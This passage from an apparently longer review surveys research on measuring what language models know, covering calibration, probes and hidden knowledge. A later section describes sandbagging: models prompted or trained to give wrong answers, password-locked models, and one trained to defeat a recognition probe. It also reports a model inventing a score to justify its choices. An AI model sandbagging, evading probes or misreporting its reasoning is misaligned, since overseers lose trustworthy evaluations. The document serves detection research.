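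Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar does not prove that the model lacks the rule. The model also has to understand the question and apply the rule to a sentence it is discussing rather than writing. A model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could have learned the rules of grammar and still fail. Comparing probabilities can recover information even from a model whose answer never changes. The small model that always said YES had a larger answer margin when YES was correct.

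### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance in its replies to prompts.

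The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. He argues that people can correct a slip if they have more time, but more time doesn't help a model, so its errors reflect its competence. This isn't quite right because, as Hu and Levy point out, a model can correct errors when it writes out its reasoning or sees worked examples. But Katzir's objection does expose a weakness in their proposal. A model's reply to a question also comes from its next-word probabilities, just following a different text. Measuring probabilities and asking questions therefore both sample the same system's dispositions, and the results of one should be called "competence" only if they predict more of what the model does elsewhere.

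*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows a related idea from research on children. Infants of six to nine months look toward an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank call such extra requirements task demands and distinguish them from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic problem more difficult, while turning it into a story adds demands that have little to do with arithmetic.

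The researchers tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no post-training. On two tasks, they compared asking the model about a text with measuring the probability it gave the text. On two others, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose the right one from a list. In one problem, a coat costs $10 less than a chair, the two cost $13 in total, and the model has to work out the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50.

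Models generally scored higher with the less demanding format, but the advantage was smaller for larger models. This trend was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and grammar, but not for puzzles like the one about the coat, and the Pythia family showed little sign of it on several tasks. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points in its training, and the less demanding formats revealed its abilities earlier.

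Part of this advantage may come from guessing. A model that cannot solve the coat problem will still prefer $1.50 to $3 about half the time, but it will almost never write "$1.50" when it has to produce an answer itself. Suppose it gives a probability of 8% to $1.50, 5% to $3 and 30% to some absurd answer. It then passes the choice between $1.50 and $3 despite having hardly solved the problem, and it fails to produce the right answer. The smallest models behaved somewhat like this. They slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but strongly preferred other answers to both.

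The grammar results are better evidence of hidden knowledge, because guessing scores 50% in both formats. Some of the smaller models hardly beat 50% when asked which of two sentences was correct, but did clearly better when Hu and Frank compared the sentences' probabilities. So a small model's wrong answer is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Hu and Frank's results do not show how far this holds for current assistants, which have been trained extensively to answer questions.

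### What a sentence's probability reflects

A probability is not a pure measure of knowledge either. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, start from the idea that a sentence's probability depends on two things: how likely anyone is to express its message, and whether the sentence expresses that message grammatically. In symbols:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

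Here s is the sentence, m is a possible message, and g is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if the writer makes an error. The sum runs over every combination of m and g. A grammatical sentence can be less probable than an ungrammatical one if its message is unlikely. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about more than one moon.

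Comparing two sentences therefore works only if they have nearly the same message. Hu and colleagues tested this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In the English pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. When they pooled all the sentences, probability separated the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones poorly. Even with corrections for length and rare words, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time.

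Evelina Leivada and colleagues had taken this poor separation as a reason not to use probabilities to test grammar at all. They argued that if a model knew the difference, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, since people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner. Hu and colleagues reply that their formula predicts overlapping probabilities even for a model that has learned the grammar. The reply seems right about grammar, but it raises a problem for anyone who wants to measure factual knowledge the same way.

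A grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one can have the same message, but a true sentence and a false one can't. For example, "Volvo makes the B58" and "BMW makes the B58" are both grammatical but have different messages. If a model gives the second a higher probability, it may be wrong about the maker, or it may have learned that people write more about BMW's B58 engine than about Volvo's B58 bus. No choice of wording removes this ambiguity completely. A direct question such as "Which company makes the B58 bus?" at least indicates that a true answer is wanted, which a bare comparison of sentences does not.

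Probabilities are also becoming harder to get. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Researchers can still estimate the probability of a short answer by sampling repeatedly. If 90 of 100 samples give that answer, the estimate is 90%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. This doesn't work for a particular sentence, because the model might not produce it once in a billion attempts.

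### Calibration

Instead of comparing probabilities, researchers can check whether they match the facts. Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 of them are correct. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To summarise a whole test, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gaps:

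calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

If the same model gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 60 are correct, this second group has no gap between confidence and accuracy. The calibration error is the average gap across the two equal groups, so the first group's 20-point gap is halved to 10 points.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for finding its mistakes. A model that gave all 200 answers 65% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, because 130 of them are correct, but the 70 wrong answers would have the same confidence as the rest. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The model that always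 gives 65% scores 0.5. The overconfident model scores about 0.55, so its confidence is slightly more useful for finding mistakes despite its worse calibration.

A model's confidence in an answer can be measured in three ways. The first is the probability of the answer's tokens, which is awkward to use when an answer has several wordings. For example, a model that gives "Volvo" 40% and "Volvo Buses" 35% is 75% confident in the company, but neither figure alone shows this. The second is agreement among repeated samples, such as eight identical answers out of ten. Experimenters can account for different wordings here by grouping answers with the same meaning. The third is the confidence the model states in words.

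In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues tested language models' calibration by comparing the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. They summarised their view in their title, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Results for stated confidence were mixed. Sabrina Mielke and colleagues found in 2022 that chatbots' expressions of doubt matched their accuracy poorly, while Katherine Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models post-trained on human ratings could state well-calibrated confidence.

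Post-training could still make token probabilities less informative. Suppose one answer to a question has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. Pre-training on text with those frequencies rewards a model most for giving the answers those same probabilities. If developers then reward the model whenever it answers correctly, it earns the reward 58% of the time by choosing in proportion to the probabilities (0.7² + 0.3²), but 70% of the time by always giving the first answer. Such training pushes the first answer's probability toward 100%, although the chance that it is right remains 70%.

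Measurements on newer models are consistent with this but don't prove it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on difficult science and trivia questions. The AUROC of the top answer's probability ranged from 0.5 to 0.75, making it at best a moderate guide to correctness. Models in thinking mode tended to put almost all their probability on one option. That may have little to do with certainty, because the reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model writes the final letter. Sampling the whole chain of thought several times is probably a better test for these models, since Smolin and Wilder traced about half of the variation in stated probabilities to the reasoning.

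### Follow-up answers as data

A statement can be useful evidence even if nobody believes it. A doctor can learn something from a patient who always denies drinking, if the denials of heavy drinkers differ from those of other people. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, apply this idea to models. After a model answers a question, they ask it about 50 more, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", and record the probability that it says yes to each. They then train a simple predictor on answers they have already marked right or wrong:

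score = weight₁ × P(yes to question 1) + … + weight₅₀ × P(yes to question 50)

The predictor also receives some ordinary confidence measures. If a model claims it can explain its answer more often when the answer is wrong, training will give the question "Can you explain your answer?" a negative weight, and a yes will lower the predicted chance that the answer is right.

Sam and colleagues compared this method with other sources of confidence. The table gives each one's AUROC for predicting which answers were correct. "Token probabilities" means a predictor trained on the probabilities of possible next tokens, though OpenAI supplied only the top five. "Stated confidence" means the model's probability of answering yes to a question about confidence after seeing the answer, which is not quite the same as a percentage it states in words.

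| Model and questions | Token probabilities | Agreement among ten samples | Stated confidence | Follow-up answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, search questions | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 70B, reading | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini, search questions | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini, reading | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini, mathematics | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
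| GPT-4o mini, programming | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

None of the three usual sources is consistently the best of the three. Stated confidence beats the other two sources for Llama, but for GPT-4o mini it falls well behind on reading questions. Follow-up answers do best in four of the six rows, by a wide margin for Llama, and offer no advantage in the remaining two rows. These are older models, and the ranking may differ for current ones.

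The method's other results suggest that the answers are useful as behavior to measure rather than as statements to believe. Replacing the follow-up questions with unrelated text usually lowered performance, but the model's responses were still informative. The method could also detect whether someone had secretly instructed GPT-4o mini to answer incorrectly, with 93% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, compared with 61% for stated confidence. It also works without access to exact probabilities. In a test on GPT-3.5, estimating them from samples lowered AUROC by less than two points.

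So what a model says can be informative even when it is false. But the predictor has to be trained on answers that people have already marked, and it can learn anything that separates the right ones from the wrong ones. It might learn to recognize hard types of question, which tells us little about whether the model knows a particular answer. Transfer to new questions only partly resolves this worry. A predictor trained on Llama's answers to reading questions reached an AUROC of 0.90 on search questions, but both sets may contain the same hard types of question.

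### Choices in place of reports

Psychologists can't ask animals how sure they are, so they let an animal skip trials and see whether it skips the ones it would have got wrong. Ackerman adapted this method for language models in the Delegate Game. A model first sees 50 questions with its own earlier answers and a record of which ones a teammate got right. For each new question, it can answer or pass the question to the teammate, and its goal is to maximise the team's correct answers.

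The team scores best when the model answers only the questions it is more likely than its teammate to get right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% on the other half, so that it scores 50% alone, and its teammate scores 60% on both halves. If the model passes on the half it finds hard, the team scores 75%. To raise the team's score above what either would score alone, the model has to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

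Ackerman had given each model the same questions beforehand to see which ones it could answer. He then calculated how closely its choices in the game followed its earlier results, after controlling for the question's topic, length and other surface features. Many models did better than chance, and newer ones tended to do better than older ones. But the highest correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, so earlier correctness accounted for at most 9% of the remaining variation in choices. When he used the spread of the model's earlier answer probabilities instead of its correctness, the best correlation rose to nearly 0.5.

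Surface features often predicted the choices as well or better. They included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people could answer the question. A model that relies on such cues is predicting how hard a question would be for someone. An outside observer could do the same, so the model's choices needn't show privileged access to its own confidence. The cues could also mislead. Several models passed more often on questions that called for a number, although they were better than average at those.

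Other habits also affect the choices. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned toward answering for themselves, and some models tended not to pass questions even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman suspects that post-training caused this tendency, which may lead a model to answer every question even when it isn't confident. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than either member alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

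The models' choices in the game were still a better measure of what they knew than their stated confidence. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were that they would get each question right, their ratings generally followed surface features more closely than their choices did, and followed the earlier answer probabilities less closely. Their explanations were even less reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified its choices by citing its score on the first 50 questions, which the game had never revealed. It claimed the score was 22% when it passed on a question and 64% when it chose to answer.

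A second test, the Second Chance Game, checks whether a model can tell what it would have answered. Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question had been wrong, without showing it to them, and asked for a different one. In a comparison condition, he told them the answer had been lost. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, in a way that random guessing or picking implausible options could not explain. Even the best models made only about half the changes that a perfect memory or simulation of their earlier answers would have allowed.

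### What models volunteer

All these tests start from questions an experimenter chose, and a model may know a great deal that nobody thinks to ask about. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) introduces a benchmark, BeQu, that instead asks a model for everything it knows about a topic. The model must reply in short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Another model then compares the statements with a Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages.

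Precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference texts support. Recall is the share of the facts in the reference texts that the model's statements cover. The overall score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

BeQu contains 10,000 subjects. Giordano and Razniewski used 500 of them for their main comparison of 20 models. The table shows the three highest-scoring models and, for contrast, the most cautious one.

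| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 26.4% | 0.378 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 25.0% | 0.370 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 34.9% | 0.370 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 8.9% | 0.160 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have the same F1 for nearly opposite reasons, so F1 is a poor description of what either model knows. Measured precision is probably too low for every model, because a true statement counts as unsupported if the reference texts don't mention it. Twenty web pages contained only 41% of the information in 200 pages. The judging model also disagreed with human judgements 17% of the time.

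Low recall is even harder to interpret, since a model can leave out facts it knows. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high, its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6% and its precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. It returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort. Extra reasoning may have helped it recall some facts, but much of the change seems to come from its stating facts more readily.

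Post-training may affect this willingness too. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that safety training taught it to avoid statements about individuals. If so, its low recall on people comes from that learned avoidance rather than a lack of knowledge.

Giordano and Razniewski also tested the models on 100 subjects they had made up, such as the Valdora Strait. The prompt told models to return an empty list if they did not know the subject, so an empty list was the right response every time. GPT-5.4 nevertheless produced statements for 22 of the subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. An empty list from Llama 4 Scout would therefore be fairly good evidence that it doesn't know the subject, while one from GPT-5.4 could also mean that it left out what it knows. Asking GPT-5.4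 specific questions about the people it skipped would help to distinguish the two.

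## Knowledge that is encoded but not expressed

Even direct questions may not reveal everything a model has encoded. Researchers look for the rest in the model's activations, usually with a probe.

### How researchers train and score a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. She collects statements that people have already labelled, runs the model on each, and records the activations at one layer and one token. She then trains a small classifier on these numbers and leaves the model itself unchanged. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

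score = weight₁ × activation₁ + … + weightₙ × activationₙ + constant

Training adjusts the probe's weights and constant until true statements tend to score higher than false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements. The choice of token matters, because the answer can come anywhere in a long reply. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) therefore locates the words of the answer first and then probes the tokens in and around them.

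Researchers often measure a probe's success by its AUROC, which here is the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it, even if the probe then classed every statement as true.

A probe's score also depends on the probe and its training data, so Belinkov (2021) asks in *Probing Classifiers* what a result such as 87.8% should be compared with. For one comparison, Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising. If a probe reaches 88% with the real labels and 80% with random ones, most of its success could come from memorising. Linear probes usually do worse on random labels than more complex probes do, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

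### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one. Any method of scoring the answers then gets a knowledge score, K:

K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher ÷ all pairs

The question about the Volvo B58 had two correct answers and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma was more likely to write "Volvo" than three of the wrong answers, but it was not more likely to write "Volvo Buses" than any of them, so K was 3/8. The experimenters also asked Gemma whether each answer was correct and ranked the answers by the probability that it would say yes, which gave a K of 5/8. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight pairs.

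A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method has a clearly higher average K than every external method. Nobody can try every external method, so Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with three: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when prompted to judge it.

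The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 hard-to-guess questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used another language model to mark them right or wrong. For 64% of the questions, the samples didn't include the answer in the data set, so the researchers added it.

To train the probe, the researchers used 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. If most of the right answers had come from questions the model could answer and most of the wrong ones from questions it couldn't, the probe could have learned to recognise familiar questions instead of correct answers.

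The probe had a higher average K than all three external methods for every model and type of question. Its relative advantage over the best external method averaged 40% (for example, 0.70 against 0.50), ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external method was always the model's verdict on proposed answers, so these models were better at checking an answer than at producing one.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so the model must have been extremely unlikely to give most of these answers. The share was 7.2% under a stricter test, which required that no correct answer appear in any wording and that the listed answer have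 a probability below 1%.

The probe was less useful for improving the models' answers. Greedy decoding was right 21.2% of the time on average, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable sampled answer and 23.7% for choosing the one the probe scored highest. When the experimenters ensured that the right answer was among the candidates, the answer the probe scored highest was right 32.0% of the time. Most of the possible gain therefore depended on answers that the models almost never produced.

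The probe's training may also have helped it. The right answers in its training data exactly matched the wording in the data set, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which can produce odd text. The probe might have learned partly to favour answers that look like database entries, and the answers the researchers added later were all database entries. In the bus example, it gave "Volvo Buses", the data set's answer, a score of 0.465 and the equally acceptable "Volvo" only 0.080. Such a preference can't explain why "Volvo" still scored higher than "BMW", but it could account for part of the 40%.

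### An answer that depends on a misplaced threshold

Villuri and colleagues found a simpler reason for a gap between activations and answers in Qwen3 0.6B, the small model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions. Each question asked whether a conclusion followed from the listed premises. Half of the conclusions were invalid, and each of these differed from a valid one by a single change, such as a negation or a swap of two names.

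The researchers trained a probe on items from 29 of 30 logical structures, tested it on items from the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The probe's AUROC was 0.964, but the model's own answer margin already had one of 0.887.

The margin averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the answer would change to NO, so the difference between valid and invalid conclusions never affected the answer. A made-up example with six conclusions shows how this happens.

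| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 2.75 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.0 | YES | 2.25 | YES |
| Valid | 4.0 | YES | 1.25 | YES |
| Invalid | 3.5 | YES | 0.75 | YES |
| Valid | 3.0 | YES | 0.25 | YES |
| Invalid | 2.5 | YES | −0.25 | NO |
| Invalid | 2.0 | YES | −0.75 | NO |

The valid conclusion has the larger margin in eight of the nine possible pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, so the AUROC is 0.89. Three of the six original answers are right. Subtracting 2.75 from every margin raises that to five, without changing the order of the margins or the AUROC.

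The same kind of correction raised the real model's accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Villuri and colleagues chose the number to subtract, about 2.93, using 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. PriDe, the correction for selection bias, removes a model's preference for an answer letter in much the same way.

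Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81%. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and left the ranking of the conclusions largely the same, so they seem mostly to have corrected the threshold. When the model reasoned at length, accuracy rose further, to 90.2%, probably because the model then worked out things it had not computed before.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model's answers contain no information about the truth. "Readout" here means the final step that turns activations into logits.

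| Case | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of a probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | Shifting the threshold |
| Information the readout misses | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absence | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Nothing that a linear probe can find |

The 0.6B model is mainly an example of a misplaced threshold, though the readout also missed a little, since the probe did better than the margin. An example of absent knowledge comes from a test in which the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a certain position. The model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, so there was hardly anything to recover. On shorter paths, the margin's AUROC was 0.59 and the probe's was 0.70.

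One result fits none of the three cases. When the experimenters told a 4B model to answer "B" for valid conclusions and "A" for invalid ones, the margin's AUROC fell as low as 0.03, which means the model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse order. Shifting the threshold cannot fix this, but someone who noticed the pattern could reverse the answers.

The probe's score of 0.964 also overstates how much knowledge of logic the model encoded. A probe reached 0.817 even when the model was given only the conclusion. Most of the invalid conclusions were negated versions of valid ones, and a negated sentence can look implausible by itself. The premises mattered far more when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped. In those cases, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

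### Whether the two results conflict

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their experiment supports this, but it doesn't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result. K compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change K, and a misplaced threshold cannot lower it.

Gekhman and colleagues also compared their probe with something very close to the answer margin. They computed the model's verdict on each proposed answer from only two logits, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect", so the verdicts rank the answers in the same order as the margin between those logits. The probe still did better than these verdicts. Villuri and colleagues list the margin among the comparisons that earlier work left out, but that is not true of Gekhman and colleagues' study.

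Model size doesn't explain the difference either. In the logic task, the gap between probe and margin was smaller in larger models. For Qwen3 8B, the AUROC was 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the margin. Gekhman and colleagues found much larger gaps in models of about the same size.

The tasks are a more likely explanation. A model can judge a logical conclusion from the premises in the prompt, but it has to recall who married whom from its training. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a related difference between facts and mathematics. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations or another model's. Over all the questions, the other model's activations were often just as useful, because both models were right or both were wrong on 75 to 80% of the questions. On factual questions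 that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations gave better predictions by about 5%. They had no advantage in mathematics.

So the activations seem to contain information about a model's recall of facts that an outside observer could not get from another model. This makes hidden factual knowledge more plausible, but the probes predicted only whether the model would be right and did not identify the right answer.

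Factual questions don't always produce a gap. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares an internal measure with the probability that Qwen2 7B calls an answer true. On three ordinary question sets, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.97 for the internal measure and 0.93 to 0.95 for the probability. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, the figures were 0.93 and 0.48. The model confidently endorsed the misconceptions, so its output probabilities were no better than chance at separating true answers from false ones. The questions that Gekhman and colleagues asked may resemble this harder set, since the models got nearly four out of five wrong.

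Differences in controls may matter too. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. A simple predictor using ten visible features, such as length and completeness, did about as well as probes or better. Answers that are short names have fewer such features, but training a predictor only on the text of the answers would show how much of the 40% gap comes from wording.

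The two results are therefore compatible. The evidence for the misplaced threshold is stronger because correcting the threshold produced right answers, while the evidence for hidden facts depends more on whether the probe detects what its designers intended.

### Facts that a different prompt can bring out

A fact may seem hidden only because the question doesn't resemble the text from which the model learned it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They gave 13 models the passage leading up to each fact and asked them either to complete the passage or to answer a question about the fact. They call a fact "encoded" if a model succeeds more than half the time on either task. Their definition differs from the encoded sense of knowing because it uses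 only the model's output.

To count as knowing the fact, a model also had to do well on four short questions without the passage. Two asked where Oasis first played, in different wordings, and two asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them directly.

The standards create part of this gap. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test independently, it would pass at least one of two tests 99% of the time and all four of the others only 66% of the time. But Gemini 3 Pro also failed more often on obscure facts, directly recalling 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from unpopular ones. Models also did worse when a question reversed the order of the original text, but not when they could pick the answer from a list.

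When models built to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. They recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that reasoning mainly helps them retrieve what they already have. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) likewise found that reasoning can let a model answer simple factual questions that it otherwise almost never could. However, a model that invents facts while reasoning is more likely to end with a false answer.

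These results suggest a limit on the finding about 1,000 samples. The models in that experiment were instructed to reply with only a name. They might have produced some of the missing answers if they had been allowed to reason first.

### Testing which answer a model recognises

A model may also give wrong answers because someone has told or trained it to. Doing badly on a test on purpose is called sandbagging, and it could make a dangerous model look safe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method called the Concealed Information Test. An examiner shows a suspect a true detail of the crime among invented ones and looks for a stronger physical response to the true one.

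Dingeto's version, Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), uses multiple-choice questions. It starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and records the activations at the end of each option. From these it computes a direction:

direction = average of (activations at the right option − mean activations at the wrong options)

For a new question, PIR multiplies each option's activations by the corresponding numbers in this direction and adds the results. PIR treats the option with the highest total as the one the model recognises. Ten known questions were enough to find a useful direction in Gemma 2 9B.

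When a prompt told eight models to give wrong answers, PIR picked the right option on 70 to 87% of the questions they knew. It picked the right option on 28 to 40% of the questions they didn't know, close to the 25% expected by chance. The table gives results for versions of Gemma 2 9B that had been trained to withhold or lose knowledge.

| Condition | PIR picks the right option |
|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger phrase | 85% |
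| Answers correctly only with a password | 93% |
| Circuit-breaking, which disrupts answers on chosen subjects | 90% |
| Unlearning, which aims to remove the knowledge | 39%, down from 85% |
| Questions the model never knew, in the unlearning test | 35% |

Dingeto interprets this as a boundary between hiding knowledge and erasing it. In the first three conditions, the right prompt can elicit the knowledge, and PIR still detects it. After unlearning, PIR performs barely better than on questions the model never knew, so it can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. This result may not establish erasure either, because other researchers have recovered much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge with a little further training.

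An auditor who doesn't know the right answers can still compare the option PIR picks with the model's answer. For the model with the trigger phrase, this comparison separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.72, while a method that used only the model's outputs reached 0.65. PIR also requires a copy of the model from before the training that changed it.

### When a wrong answer shows ignorance

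Suppose an examiner knows the right answer to a question that a model gets wrong, and the model is equally likely to be hiding the answer or not to have it. If a PIR reading picks the right option 85% of the time when the model is hiding the answer and 30% of the time when it doesn't have it, a reading that picks the right option raises the probability that the model has the answer from 50% to 74%, while one that picks another option lowers it to 18%. One reading leaves considerable doubt, but the two rates would be easy to tell apart over a hundred questions.

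How to interpret a wrong answer also depends on how the model failed. If a misplaced threshold may have caused the error, as with the model that always answered YES, the examiner should first check the margin or add worked examples to the prompt. If a model never names the right spouse in 1,000 attempts, it doesn't know the answer in the behavioural sense, at least for prompts of that kind, but it may still know it in the encoded sense. The evidence that a model lacks the knowledge is strongest when varied prompts, the margin and a probe all fail to reveal it, as nearly happened on the ant's longer paths. Even then, a different probe might succeed.

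Sometimes a model's answers reveal knowledge that a probe misses. Dingeto trained a model to sandbag and also to defeat PIR. With the trigger phrase, the model still answered 71% of the questions correctly. Without the phrase, PIR and several other probes did no better than on questions whose answers the model didn't know. But the model chose the right option only 11% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. A model can avoid the right answer that consistently only if it has some information about which option is right.

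## Whether readings of internal states are better evidence

A probe reads a model's activations without relying on anything the model says, so it seems to avoid the faults of the model's answers, as premise 5 claims. But it can mislead in other ways. It may learn its task from the training labels or from surface features of the text, read information that the model never uses, or track a property that usually goes with truth, such as being widely believed.

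### What a probe can learn without the model's help

The activations at a word usually identify the word, so a flexible enough probe can memorise a separate label for every word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much this affects probe results. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared.

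selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the neural network could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising words. The control task also changed which layer looked better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0 and 31.4). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

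However, low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74% on random tags. By that measure it would be the least selective method tested, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a random task.

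A control also has to test for the particular shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought would still lead to a right answer when transplanted into another run. Early activations worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. The experimenters therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was on average 0.28 higher than the controls' for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

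When a model writes its own answers, the wrong ones may be recognizable from the text. In predicting whether a 4B model's written conclusions were correct, Villuri and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.947 from ten visible features and 0.818 from their probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone could spot. Before the answer began, four measures of the question's difficulty, such as the number of premises, predicted correctness better than any probe.

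The correctness labels were also a problem. Scoring by keyword overlap marked 15.7% of conclusions as correct, but scoring by two strong language models marked only 5.5%. Keyword overlap depends partly on how an answer looks, so a probe that detected the answer's appearance seemed to detect correctness.

The activations may still contain more than surface clues, but this kind of experiment can't establish that. An experimenter can remove the surface clues instead. In the task about an ant on a grid, each wrong position was the true endpoint of some other path, and a probe that saw only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500. The probe that read the model's activations scored 0.70 on short paths, so it must have detected something the model had worked out from the moves.

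### Information the model does not use

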